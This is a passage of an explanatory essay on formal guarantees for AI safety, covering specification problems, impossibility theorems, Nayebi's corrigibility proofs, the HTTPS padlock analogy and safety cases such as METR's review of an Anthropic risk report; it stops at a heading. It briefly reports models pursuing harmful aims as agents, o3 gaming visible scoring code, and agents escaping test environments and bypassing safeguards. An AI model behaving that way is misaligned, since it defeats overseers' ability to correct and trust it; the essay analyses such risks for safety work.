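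Researchers have proposed partial repairs for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the repairs undermine one another. Collecting more data about what people prefer will also record any conflicts between their values. A system given several objectives instead of one still has to choose an action, and data about preferences can't show how much weight each objective deserves. Both repairs go out of date when the concepts change.

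Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops responding to the process it governs. Monthly retraining doesn't avoid this, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri instead proposes "open specification", in which an AI system's understanding of values keeps developing through contact with people and with the consequences of its own actions.

Spizzirri says the argument rules out only the known repairs, not every conceivable fixed specification. It doesn't show that specification is useless or that values can't be represented formally, and Spizzirri doesn't want developers to abandon current training methods. Fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring. Whether anyone can build an open specification remains an empirical question.

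Hume's and Berlin's problems are weak reasons to prefer open specification, because they apply to it as well. Spizzirri concedes that nothing can close the gap between facts and values, and that an open system would still have to choose between conflicting values whenever it acts. A hospital can also decide that patients' hearing matters, and defend that decision, without deriving it from data. Tossing a coin between two equally defensible painkillers serves the patient well, so an arbitrary choice isn't always a failure, though Spizzirri treats it as giving up the claim to alignment.

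The extended frame problem is a better argument, but Spizzirri applies it too widely by claiming that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the future. A limit of 400 milligrams for patients with kidney disease means the same thing after millions of people start using AI. The meanings of broad concepts such as consent and honesty are more likely to change. Even for these, Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the mismatch tolerable, and expects trouble when AI systems learn to exploit it faster than developers can revise the specification. Philosophical argument can't settle whether AI systems will learn that quickly.

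Spizzirri cites Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models pursued harmful aims when acting as agents, although they had seemed well behaved in ordinary tests. This supports the claim that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. It doesn't show that fixed specifications are the cause, since nobody has an open system to compare them with.

Spizzirri acknowledges that under open specification an AI's values might drift away from people's, that someone might manipulate how those values develop, and that the system would be at least as hard to check as one with a fixed specification. Spizzirri thinks people could manage these risks by watching the system develop and stepping in when something goes wrong, as psychologists do with children. But adults know more than small children and have power over them, whereas the worry here is about AI systems that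 surpass their overseers. Spizzirri also proposes verifying how the values develop, including whether the system responds to moral reasons. A verifier would need a specification for that too, and "responds to moral reasons" looks no easier to formalise than "does no harm".

### Forbidding outcomes instead of defining the good

Ammann's main reply to such worries, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a specification needn't describe everything people value. It can mark out the situations that a system must never enter, and developers can state what they want it to achieve separately. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. If sₜ is the state of the patient at time t, G the set of goal states and F the set of forbidden ones, the system must ensure that

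sₜ is in G at some time t, and sₜ is never in F.

For the drug pump described earlier, G might contain the states in which the patient reports little pain, and F the states in which the patient's blood contains more than 10 units of the drug. The hospital can write both rules without a theory of a good life. The rule about F would also have excluded heavy sedation, as long as that takes more than 10 units.

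Physical harm is the easiest of the three to specify, because doctors can measure drug levels and know roughly which ones are dangerous. Someone still has to judge where the forbidden range begins, since a lower limit on a painkiller protects hearing but leaves some patients in pain. For fairness, a hospital could forbid false-positive rates that differ by more than five percentage points between groups of patients, but only after choosing that measure over the others. Honesty is the hardest to specify. Software can reject a citation to a study that doesn't exist, but not a leaflet that misleads by omission.

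In a comment that Ammann quotes, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised the more general objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require perfect knowledge of how uncertain one's own predictions are. Ammann's approach avoids some of this difficulty by staying with subjects that scientists understand well. But a forbidden region can exclude only dangers that somebody has described in terms of the model.

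Ammann also suggests checking only that a backup controller could still return the system to safety, as in the rule that always left room for the pump to stop. This may be easier to specify than safety as a whole, but engineers must still define recovery. If they define it as the drug level returning to normal, a patient who survives an overdose with lasting hearing loss would count as recovered.

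### Looking for loopholes and inviting challenges

Testers can look for loopholes before a specification is used, with the same kind of search that would find them in use. Ammann proposes using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification, so that its writers can revise it. In the pain-relief example, a tester who examined 50,000 random schedules would have a 99.3% chance of finding one that causes heavy sedation. A person would then have to recognise the sedation as a problem, which is easy here but may not be when the harm is subtle.

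Such a test would probably miss rarer loopholes. If one schedule in ten million had a different fault, the same tester would have only a 0.5% chance of finding it, while an AI that later searched 100 million schedules would almost certainly find it. Testers therefore need to search at least as hard as the system they are testing, or limit how hard it searches.

Ammann also counts it as an advantage that anyone can read and criticise a formal specification. Constitutional AI uses written principles too, but she notes that it isn't entirely clear how these affect a model's behaviour. If the hospital published its dose table, a kidney specialist could see that it has no column for kidney function. Publication also shows the rule to anyone who wants to exploit it, and o3 gamed its score far more often on the tasks where it could see the scoring code. But hiding the rule would be a poor defence,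 since an AI that gets enough feedback can work out much of it. It usually makes more sense to publish the rule and keep some of the test cases secret.

### Deciding which risks are acceptable

If AI can write and check proofs easily, people's main job will be to get the specifications and assumptions right. In the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann proposes research on this. One strand would develop tools that help people put their goals into words, along with knowledge they have never written down or that is spread across several people. Other tools would translate between informal intentions and formal rules, and show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

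The plan suggests that a specification might limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If H is the harm, a the proposed action and δ the largest acceptable increase in risk, the rule is

P(H | a) − P(H | do nothing) ≤ δ.

Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance of dying with it. A rule that forbids any action with more than a 1% risk of death would block the operation. A relative rule, which forbids an action only if it raises the risk of death by more than δ compared with doing nothing, would allow it. But the hospital has to decide what "doing nothing" means. If it means giving a drug treatment that carries a 3% risk of death, the operation adds two percentage points of risk, and the relative rule would forbid it if δ were one percentage point.

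ARIA also wants the people a specification affects to deliberate about which risks are acceptable, and it is interested in mathematical methods for combining their preferences when they disagree. Suppose that a painkiller can damage hearing and a hospital has to set one standard dose. Patients in severe pain and patients who are musicians rate how much better each dose would be than no drug:

| Dose | Patients in severe pain | Musicians | Sum | Product |
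|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Low | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Adding the ratings favours the high dose. Multiplying them, as in the mathematician John Nash's bargaining method, favours the medium dose, because a very small gain for either side makes the product small. The arithmetic can't show which method is fairer. Spizzirri makes the same point about any higher-level rule for settling conflicts between values, since people can disagree about that rule too.

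People often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was legitimate, as most losing voters do after an election. Ammann says specifications should be "defensibly close" to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. How close they get depends partly on who takes part, and a panel with no kidney patients could easily approve the dose table that harms them.

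## Do impossibility theorems show that no guarantee can be had?

No. Theorems proved between the 1930s and the 1950s show that no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe. Several recent papers conclude that nobody can prove a highly capable AI system safe, but this doesn't follow from the theorems. People can prove useful facts about systems they design with a proof in mind, although each proof depends on its assumptions.

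### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H outputs "halts" and stop if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. A question like this one, which no procedure can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable.

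In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is "never prints a dose above 400 milligrams". Take any program P and any input w, and build a new program Q:

1. Run P on w, without printing anything.
2. If P finishes, print 1,000.

Q breaks the limit exactly when P halts on w. A checker that could always tell whether a program respects the limit could therefore be used on Q to solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. The same would be true of alignment if someone defined it formally as a property of a program's behaviour.

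### No general procedure and no provable case

The safeguard described earlier prints the smaller of a model's suggested dose and a limit, here 400 milligrams. It provably never prints more than 400, because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. This holds even if the model runs forever on some inputs, because the program then prints nothing.

Rice's theorem applies to this property, yet this program provably has it. The theorem supports only the first of these two claims:

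- No procedure gives the right answer for every program.
- Nobody can prove that any program has the property.

Inferring the second claim from the first is a category error, because it treats a fact about a class of programs as a fact about each program in it. It is like concluding that doctors can't diagnose a broken arm because no doctor can diagnose every illness.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) use the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if the model behind the safeguard is unpredictable in this sense, the program will never print more than 400.

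### Hard in the worst case

A neural network of fixed size always finishes running, so a computer can in principle settle whether it obeys a precise rule, but this may take too long. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of the common kind whose units replace negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether any input in a given range makes the output break a rule is NP-complete. Running the network on such an input confirms the violation quickly, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

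Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for each condition

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results, so with n conditions the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies all of them. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

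Katz and colleagues also verified 45 real networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units, which can be active or inactive in up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Their method considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, and it could ignore many units altogether. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on this method to verify convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

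*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes its strongest claim when it says that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, and these aircraft networks are a counterexample. One of Yao's arguments is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is the corresponding result for showing that no violation exists. But that result is about the hardest systems to verify. A guarantee has to cover the worst input to one system, but the method used to prove it doesn't have to work on the hardest system anyone could build.

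Yao also argues that safe systems have measure zero, meaning that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being safe. But designers don't pick systems at random. The diagonal of a square has zero area, yet a programmer can produce a point on it by setting the second coordinate equal to the first.

Yao's "Enumeration Paradox" is a better argument. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to teach a system to be safe they would need examples that only such a list could supply. This is a serious problem for a rule like "avoid harm", which depends on too many details of context to list, but much less serious for a limit like "never print more than 400", which can be written in one line.

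### Halting by design

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but does not make the mistake of concluding that no guarantee can be had. It recommends building AI systems from parts with proven properties. In its main example, a judge program inspects each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default that it accepts. The system's final output therefore always passes the judge, provided that the model halts. Developers can ensure that it halts by adding a counter that stops it after a set number of steps.

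Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. They also say that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its alignment decidable but doesn't make it aligned. Even the claim about decidability is too strong if there is no limit on the inputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and print 1,000 if P has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but whether it ever prints 1,000 depends on whether P halts, which is undecidable.

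A fixed limit on the total number of steps solves this problem, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input. A computer could in principle try every input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs of just 1,000 bits, so the developers would still need a proof.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims that no AI can be both truly general and verifiably safe. One of its arguments uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite computers. But a hospital needs a guarantee only for its own computers, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle check any one fixed, finite system.

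Another argument concerns AI systems that modify themselves. If a way of rewriting programs can make a safe program unsafe, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next version will be as safe as the last. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

This is the same mistaken inference. Suppose a program prints the same dose for everyone, starting at 0 milligrams. Every night it rewrites itself to print one milligram more, returning to 0 after 399. The rewriting rule would also turn a program that prints 400 into one that prints 500. If the limit is 400, the rule can make a safe program unsafe, so the theorem applies to it. But this program never prints 400, so every future version will respect the limit, even though the program never stops changing.

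Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply if developers allow only modifications that preserve the property, though this restriction would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to understand everything the AI does, but the program that caps the dose at 400 does so without any understanding of the model.

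### A question that one system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

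In the simplest version of the proof, a program G asks the AI system A whether G always halts. G loops forever if A answers "yes" and halts otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. So G halts, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give that answer. By the definition above, A is not an AGI.

The same trick works on people. Suppose Alice is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, and someone writes a program that asks her whether it will halt and loops forever if she says "yes". Alice can't truthfully say "yes", but her colleague Bob can. By this definition, Alice would lack general intelligence too.

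Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result doesn't rule out combining safety, trust and general ability under looser definitions that could still be useful. The result also doesn't show that nobody can build a safe system or know that it is safe, because the proof assumes both. The system can answer "don't know" to G and remain safe.

### Reading a system instead of querying it

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound (certify no bad system), complete (certify every good one) and fast all at once. Agarwal gives two reasons and treats them as independent. The first, the semantic barrier, combines Rice's theorem with the result of Katz and colleagues. The second, the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs.

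Agarwal illustrates both with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means that

θ ≤ 0.05.

A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06 isn't. Their outputs differ only when x is above 0.04 and no greater than 0.06. If a verifier tries only inputs outside that range, it gets the same outputs from both systems. A sound verifier must then reject both, even though the first is aligned.

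But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare one number with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definition allows such a verifier, since the verifier receives the system itself as input. The proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it, but the definition doesn't include this restriction.

Even a verifier limited to queries can do well here by testing x = 0.05, where the system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. It would wrongly reject only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general lower bound on such errors rules out this strategy by letting an adversary choose the cut-off after the verifier has chosen its queries.

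Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems were easy. That is wrong for the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, because a verifier could then read the weights and quickly determine whether any input in the range breaks the rule. The barrier is real for people who can only send questions to a system, including most customers of AI companies.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier that reads the weights. The network has two inputs and 32 hidden units, and its output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Using the range calculation described earlier, the verifier certified a region that covers 49% of these inputs and contains infinitely many points. It gave no verdict for regions covering 64% or more. The experiment doesn't show whether the network obeyed the rule throughout those larger regions, so the verifier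 may have been right not to certify them. An exact method could probably settle this for such a small network.

### Verifiers that reject good systems

The semantic barrier still leaves a real trade-off. Unless NP-complete problems are easy, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all neural networks, but Agarwal points out that a verifier can have any two of these:

| Method | What it gives up | What a hospital would notice |
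|---|---|---|
| Exact search, as in the work of Katz and colleagues | Speed | Some checks might never finish |
| Calculating ranges | Completeness | Some good programs get no certificate |
| Testing on examples | Soundness | Some bad programs pass |

Giving up completeness is often the smallest sacrifice. Suppose that 100 companies offer the hospital a dosing program, and 60 of the programs respect the limit. An incomplete verifier certifies 20, all of them among the 60. It rejects 40 good programs, but the hospital needs only one. Such a verifier is useless only if it rejects every program that can do the job. The other companies can also rewrite their programs in a form that the verifier can handle, as programmers already do when a compiler rejects correct code because it can't confirm that the code handles its data consistently.

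Omohundro makes a similar point in reply to critics of provable safety. He wants engineers to write down their safety rules and build systems from explicit formal models, so that each system comes with a proof. He doesn't claim that formal methods can guarantee every property people want.

### Safe programs without a proof

Omohundro also claims that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, there is a formal proof of any safety property that a system has. But a statement can be true of one system without following from the axioms that describe it, as in the example of the locked door.

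The halting problem shows that this gap is unavoidable for programs with unlimited memory. Suppose that every program that respects the 400-milligram limit could be proved to do so from some fixed set of true axioms. A computer could then run any program on more and more inputs while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually find either an overdose or a proof. It could therefore decide whether any given program respects the limit, which Rice's theorem rules out. So whatever true axioms people choose, some programs respect the limit but can't be proved to do so from those axioms.

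The completeness theorem is consistent with this, because axioms for arithmetic also fit structures with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In one of these structures, a program that is actually safe may print an overdose after one of these extra "numbers" of steps.

For a fully described computer with finite memory, a proof could list everything the computer might do. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so that proof could be far too long to write down. This strengthens Omohundro's case for design, since engineers can choose systems that have short proofs.

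### A formal guarantee of corrigibility

Aran Nayebi had two papers accepted for the AI conference AAAI 2026, one mainly about barriers to alignment and the other about what remains possible. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of both, explains that in the worst case, the communication needed to align AI systems with people grows in proportion to the number of values involved. Nayebi therefore looks for a small set of values that could be enough for safety.

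The chosen target is corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and lets people switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single unrestricted reward can ensure this in every environment, and then gives the agent five separate goals. In order of priority, they are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The agent maximises

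U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights α are large enough at the top that success at the task can never outweigh disobedience.

For example, let the weights be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, and let the task reward range from −10 to 10. An agent that acts without waiting for approval loses 86 points, because U₁ falls from 1 to −1. At best it gains 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task, a total of 85, so it always does better by waiting.

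This is a real proof, but it assumes that the agent maximises exactly this sum, and nobody knows how to make sure that a trained language model does. A commenter on the summary worried that an agent might focus entirely on its top priority, because it could never be certain of having secured it. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals concern only the current step, so the agent can satisfy them without predicting the future. The commenter accepted the mathematics, but still thought it would be hard to build an AI that works this way.

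Corrigibility also doesn't ensure good results. In one of Nayebi's examples, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm because its overseer approves everything. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action is expected to do more harm than good.

Over many steps, the guarantee weakens quickly if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly. The limit on the probability of failure is proportional to the size of the errors, but also to

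1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,

where T is the number of steps and γ is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. Nayebi's conditions on the weights can require γ to be below one third, unless developers also restrict the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.3, the sum is about 73,000 after ten steps, so even tiny errors could leave no useful guarantee.

Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that a hacker has altered, will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is zero. The test in the proof estimates how often the agent breaks the rules and passes the agent if the estimate is below one quarter, so an agent that breaks them in a fifth of its runs could pass. A stricter test could put a much lower limit on the failure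 rate, but sampling alone can't show that the rate is zero.

### What the theorems rule out

Suppose a regulator wants software that can always determine correctly whether any AI system, however its developers wrote it, will ever break a certain rule. Rice's theorem rules this out for programs in general. Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in theory, but it could take longer than the age of the universe. A regulator that approves only systems with a proof of safety will also reject some safe ones.

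The regulator could instead require developers to submit a proof with each system. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the regulator wouldn't need a method that works on every system. Developers would have to give up designs they couldn't prove safe, including some of the most capable. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict AI agents in this way and recommends repeated short checks, backed by ways to detect and respond to failures.

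## Why do these errors recur, and how can a reader detect them?

These errors recur partly because words such as "secure" and "verified" have a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. Engineers also learn to leave out context, and a precise guarantee is easier to sell than a judgement. A reader can detect them by asking exactly what someone has verified and who has shown that this protects people. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already set out such reasoning in documents called safety cases.

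### The browser padlock

From the 1990s, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the data passing between browser and site. HTTPS requires a certificate, and the most basic kind shows only that the site's operator controls its domain name. A criminal can register a name that looks like a bank's and get a certificate for it. The padlock on that site correctly indicates an encrypted connection, but the criminal still receives any password the victim enters.

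Fake sites of this kind, known as phishing sites, adopted HTTPS quickly. APWG, an industry association, reported in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* that almost a quarter used it, up from less than 3% a year before. The share was almost three quarters by the end of 2019, according to the *4th Quarter 2019* edition. In the *2nd Quarter 2021* edition, APWG put it at 82% and reported that 90% of the certificates were the basic kind.

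The early figures help explain the mistake. When under 3% of phishing sites had a padlock, having one was evidence that a site was honest, although the padlock never certified honesty. If 30% of honest sites had one at the time, it was more than ten times as common on honest sites as on phishing sites. If 95% of honest sites and 82% of phishing sites have one, it is less than 1.2 times as common. Proofs about AI could become weaker evidence in the same way. The first companies to offer them may be unusually careful, but careless companies can later use the same software.

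Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. When asked what the padlock meant, 74% included "the website is secure" among their answers, and 51% included that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% thought it meant a secure connection and nothing more. Participants had also seen a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, and 74% said they would probably continue with their order when it showed the padlock, compared with 50% when it showed no icon. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice icons more in a survey than in ordinary browsing, and even in this survey most of those shown the padlock didn't mention it when explaining their judgement.

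Google replaced the padlock in September 2023 with an icon of two sliders. Google said in its announcement, quoted in 9to5Google's *Chrome replacing HTTPS lock icon as part of Material You redesign* (2023), that the misunderstanding was "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. Chrome kept its warning for unencrypted sites. That warning is easier to interpret correctly, because an unencrypted connection is a problem even if the site is honest.

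### Words with two meanings

The padlock misled people without any false statement, and some common words can do the same:

| Word | Technical meaning | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Other parts of the system depend on it | It deserves to be relied on |
| Secure | It resists certain specified attacks | It is safe to use |
| Verified | Someone has proved or checked a stated property | Someone has confirmed that it is all right |
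| Safe | It never does certain specified things | It won't hurt anyone |

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure could break the system's security guarantee. Engineers therefore try to use as few as possible, but a customer may think that a product with five is better than one with two.

British members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it. They say that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards, have damaged that trust. An agent can break out of a test environment even on trusted hardware, so a company could truthfully reply that its agents run on such hardware without addressing the concern.

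An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is called an equivocation. For example:

1. This model's answers are verified.
2. People can rely on verified answers.
3. Therefore people can rely on this model's answers.

The first statement may be true if "verified" means that the answers came from a particular set of weights. The second is plausible if "verified" means that someone has checked that the answers are right. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both statements.

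### Five traps of abstraction

Programmers rely on abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this goes wrong when the aim is fairness. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts, so calling software fair without regard to its setting is a category error. They describe five traps:

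- **Framing:** leaving out the people who act on the software's output
- **Portability:** moving a solution to a setting it wasn't designed for
- **Formalism:** treating a formula as the full meaning of a social concept
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how the software changes people's behaviour
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best solution must be technical

Courts illustrate the framing trap. Suppose software recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups before trial. If judges always follow it for one group but overrule a quarter of its release recommendations for the other, they release 60% of the first group and only 45% of the second. The guarantee that the software recommends release at equal rates still holds, but it doesn't cover the judges' decisions, which determine who is released.

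American employment law shows how the formalism trap works. Under a federal guideline, a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 70%. Software can easily compute this, and researchers have turned the guideline into a formal measure of bias. But the ratio is only the first step in the legal process, and a program that computes nothing else leaves out the later steps. The employer can show that the test was related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can then show that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminated less.

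Selbst and colleagues also point out that firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A measure based only on outcomes gives the same result in both cases. They conclude that procedure, context and political disagreement are part of what fairness means, so a better formula wouldn't solve the problem.

The portability trap arises because programmers value code they can reuse. They can use the same method to predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee, even though fairness may require different things in each case. Selbst and colleagues compare this with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because their designers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

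Formal proofs are particularly easy to misuse in this way. If a hospital copies a dosing program from an adult ward to a children's ward, the proof that the program never exceeds the limits in its table remains valid. But the bridging premise, that those limits are safe for the patients, was established for adults, so someone has to establish it separately for children.

Selbst and colleagues recommend including people in the description of a system. A fact about a court's software could then support a claim about the court's fairness, once someone has studied how judges use the software. Selbst and colleagues go too far if they mean that no fact about software can support such a claim. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more precisely. Every large organisation needs abstraction because its departments can't tell one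 another everything, but abstraction does harm when it leaves out context that matters.

### The appeal of a precise guarantee

Incentives probably make these errors more common, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In the padlock survey, the icon made people much more willing to order from the same shop. A seller can therefore profit from the everyday meaning of a security claim while promising only the technical one.

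Work on precise guarantees is also easier to fund. A funder can tell whether a team has finished a proof, but needs judgement to decide whether a model has become more honest. Selbst and colleagues mention similar pressures on researchers, who need to publish new algorithms, and on programmers, who want modules they can reuse. They warn of "rhetorical closure", in which people declare a problem solved after redefining it as one they can solve.

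Regulators also have good reasons to like precise rules. Anyone can calculate whether one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's, while deciding whether a hiring test was necessary may take a long legal dispute. A precise rule also lets companies know in advance what they must do. These advantages can justify the rule, even though meeting it doesn't guarantee fairness.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace, later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams that connect a main claim to smaller claims and then to evidence.

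A simplified safety case for an airliner might contain these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Bird strikes won't make this airliner crash |
| Argument | If a bird disables one engine, the airliner can land safely with the other |
| Evidence | Engineers have fired birds into running engines and flown the airliner on one engine |
| Assumption | Birds won't disable both engines on the same flight |
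| Possible defeater | A flock of geese could hit both engines, as happened over New York in 2009 |

A defeater is a reason an argument might fail even if its evidence is correct. Engineers who find one can change the design, collect more evidence or narrow the claim.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for an AI system because it claims that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and goes straight to the evidence. Without an argument, readers can't tell why the evidence should rule out attacks that nobody tested.

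*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument about advanced AI: that the system can't cause a given harm (inability), that it could but safeguards will stop it (control), and that it could but won't (trustworthiness). A formal proof may support any of these, although *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that evidence about how such opaque systems behave has to come from observation.

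### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that made this kind of argument. One section claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its entry-level AI researchers, and treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

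METR examined the argument in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, for several reasons:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero.
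- Five employees first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify, which could have made them feel pressure to report a lower risk. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted this as a "no".
- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields, such as biology.
- AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example if people chose the research direction and AI did everything else.

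The third point concerns a missing bridging premise, which METR thought was probably true but wanted Anthropic to argue for. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions.

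### Critics of safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name but not enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers tend to write one when a model is ready for release and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe mainly because of decisions made throughout their design. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to justify what the company was going to do anyway.

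Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects developers to write bad safety cases, and he worries that employees trying to show that a model is safe will look less hard for evidence that it isn't. He would prefer companies to report the risks instead, perhaps with a safety case for others to criticise.

Anthropic's survey suggests that changing the format isn't enough. The survey was part of a risk report, but Anthropic told employees that their answers would help rule a danger in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. The outside review did more to expose the problem than the format did.

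*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### Five questions to ask

Most readers will never write a safety case, but they can use its structure to test a claim about an AI system:

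1. What exactly has someone verified?
2. What is it a property of: a run, a record, a program, a model or something else?
3. Which assumptions does it depend on?
4. What do people want to be assured of?
5. Who has shown the bridging premise that connects the two, and how?

If the answers to the second and fourth questions are about different kinds of things, the reader should look for a category error. The argument is incomplete without a stated premise connecting the two, and the reader can ask for evidence for any such premise.

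### Testing a hospital's medication agent

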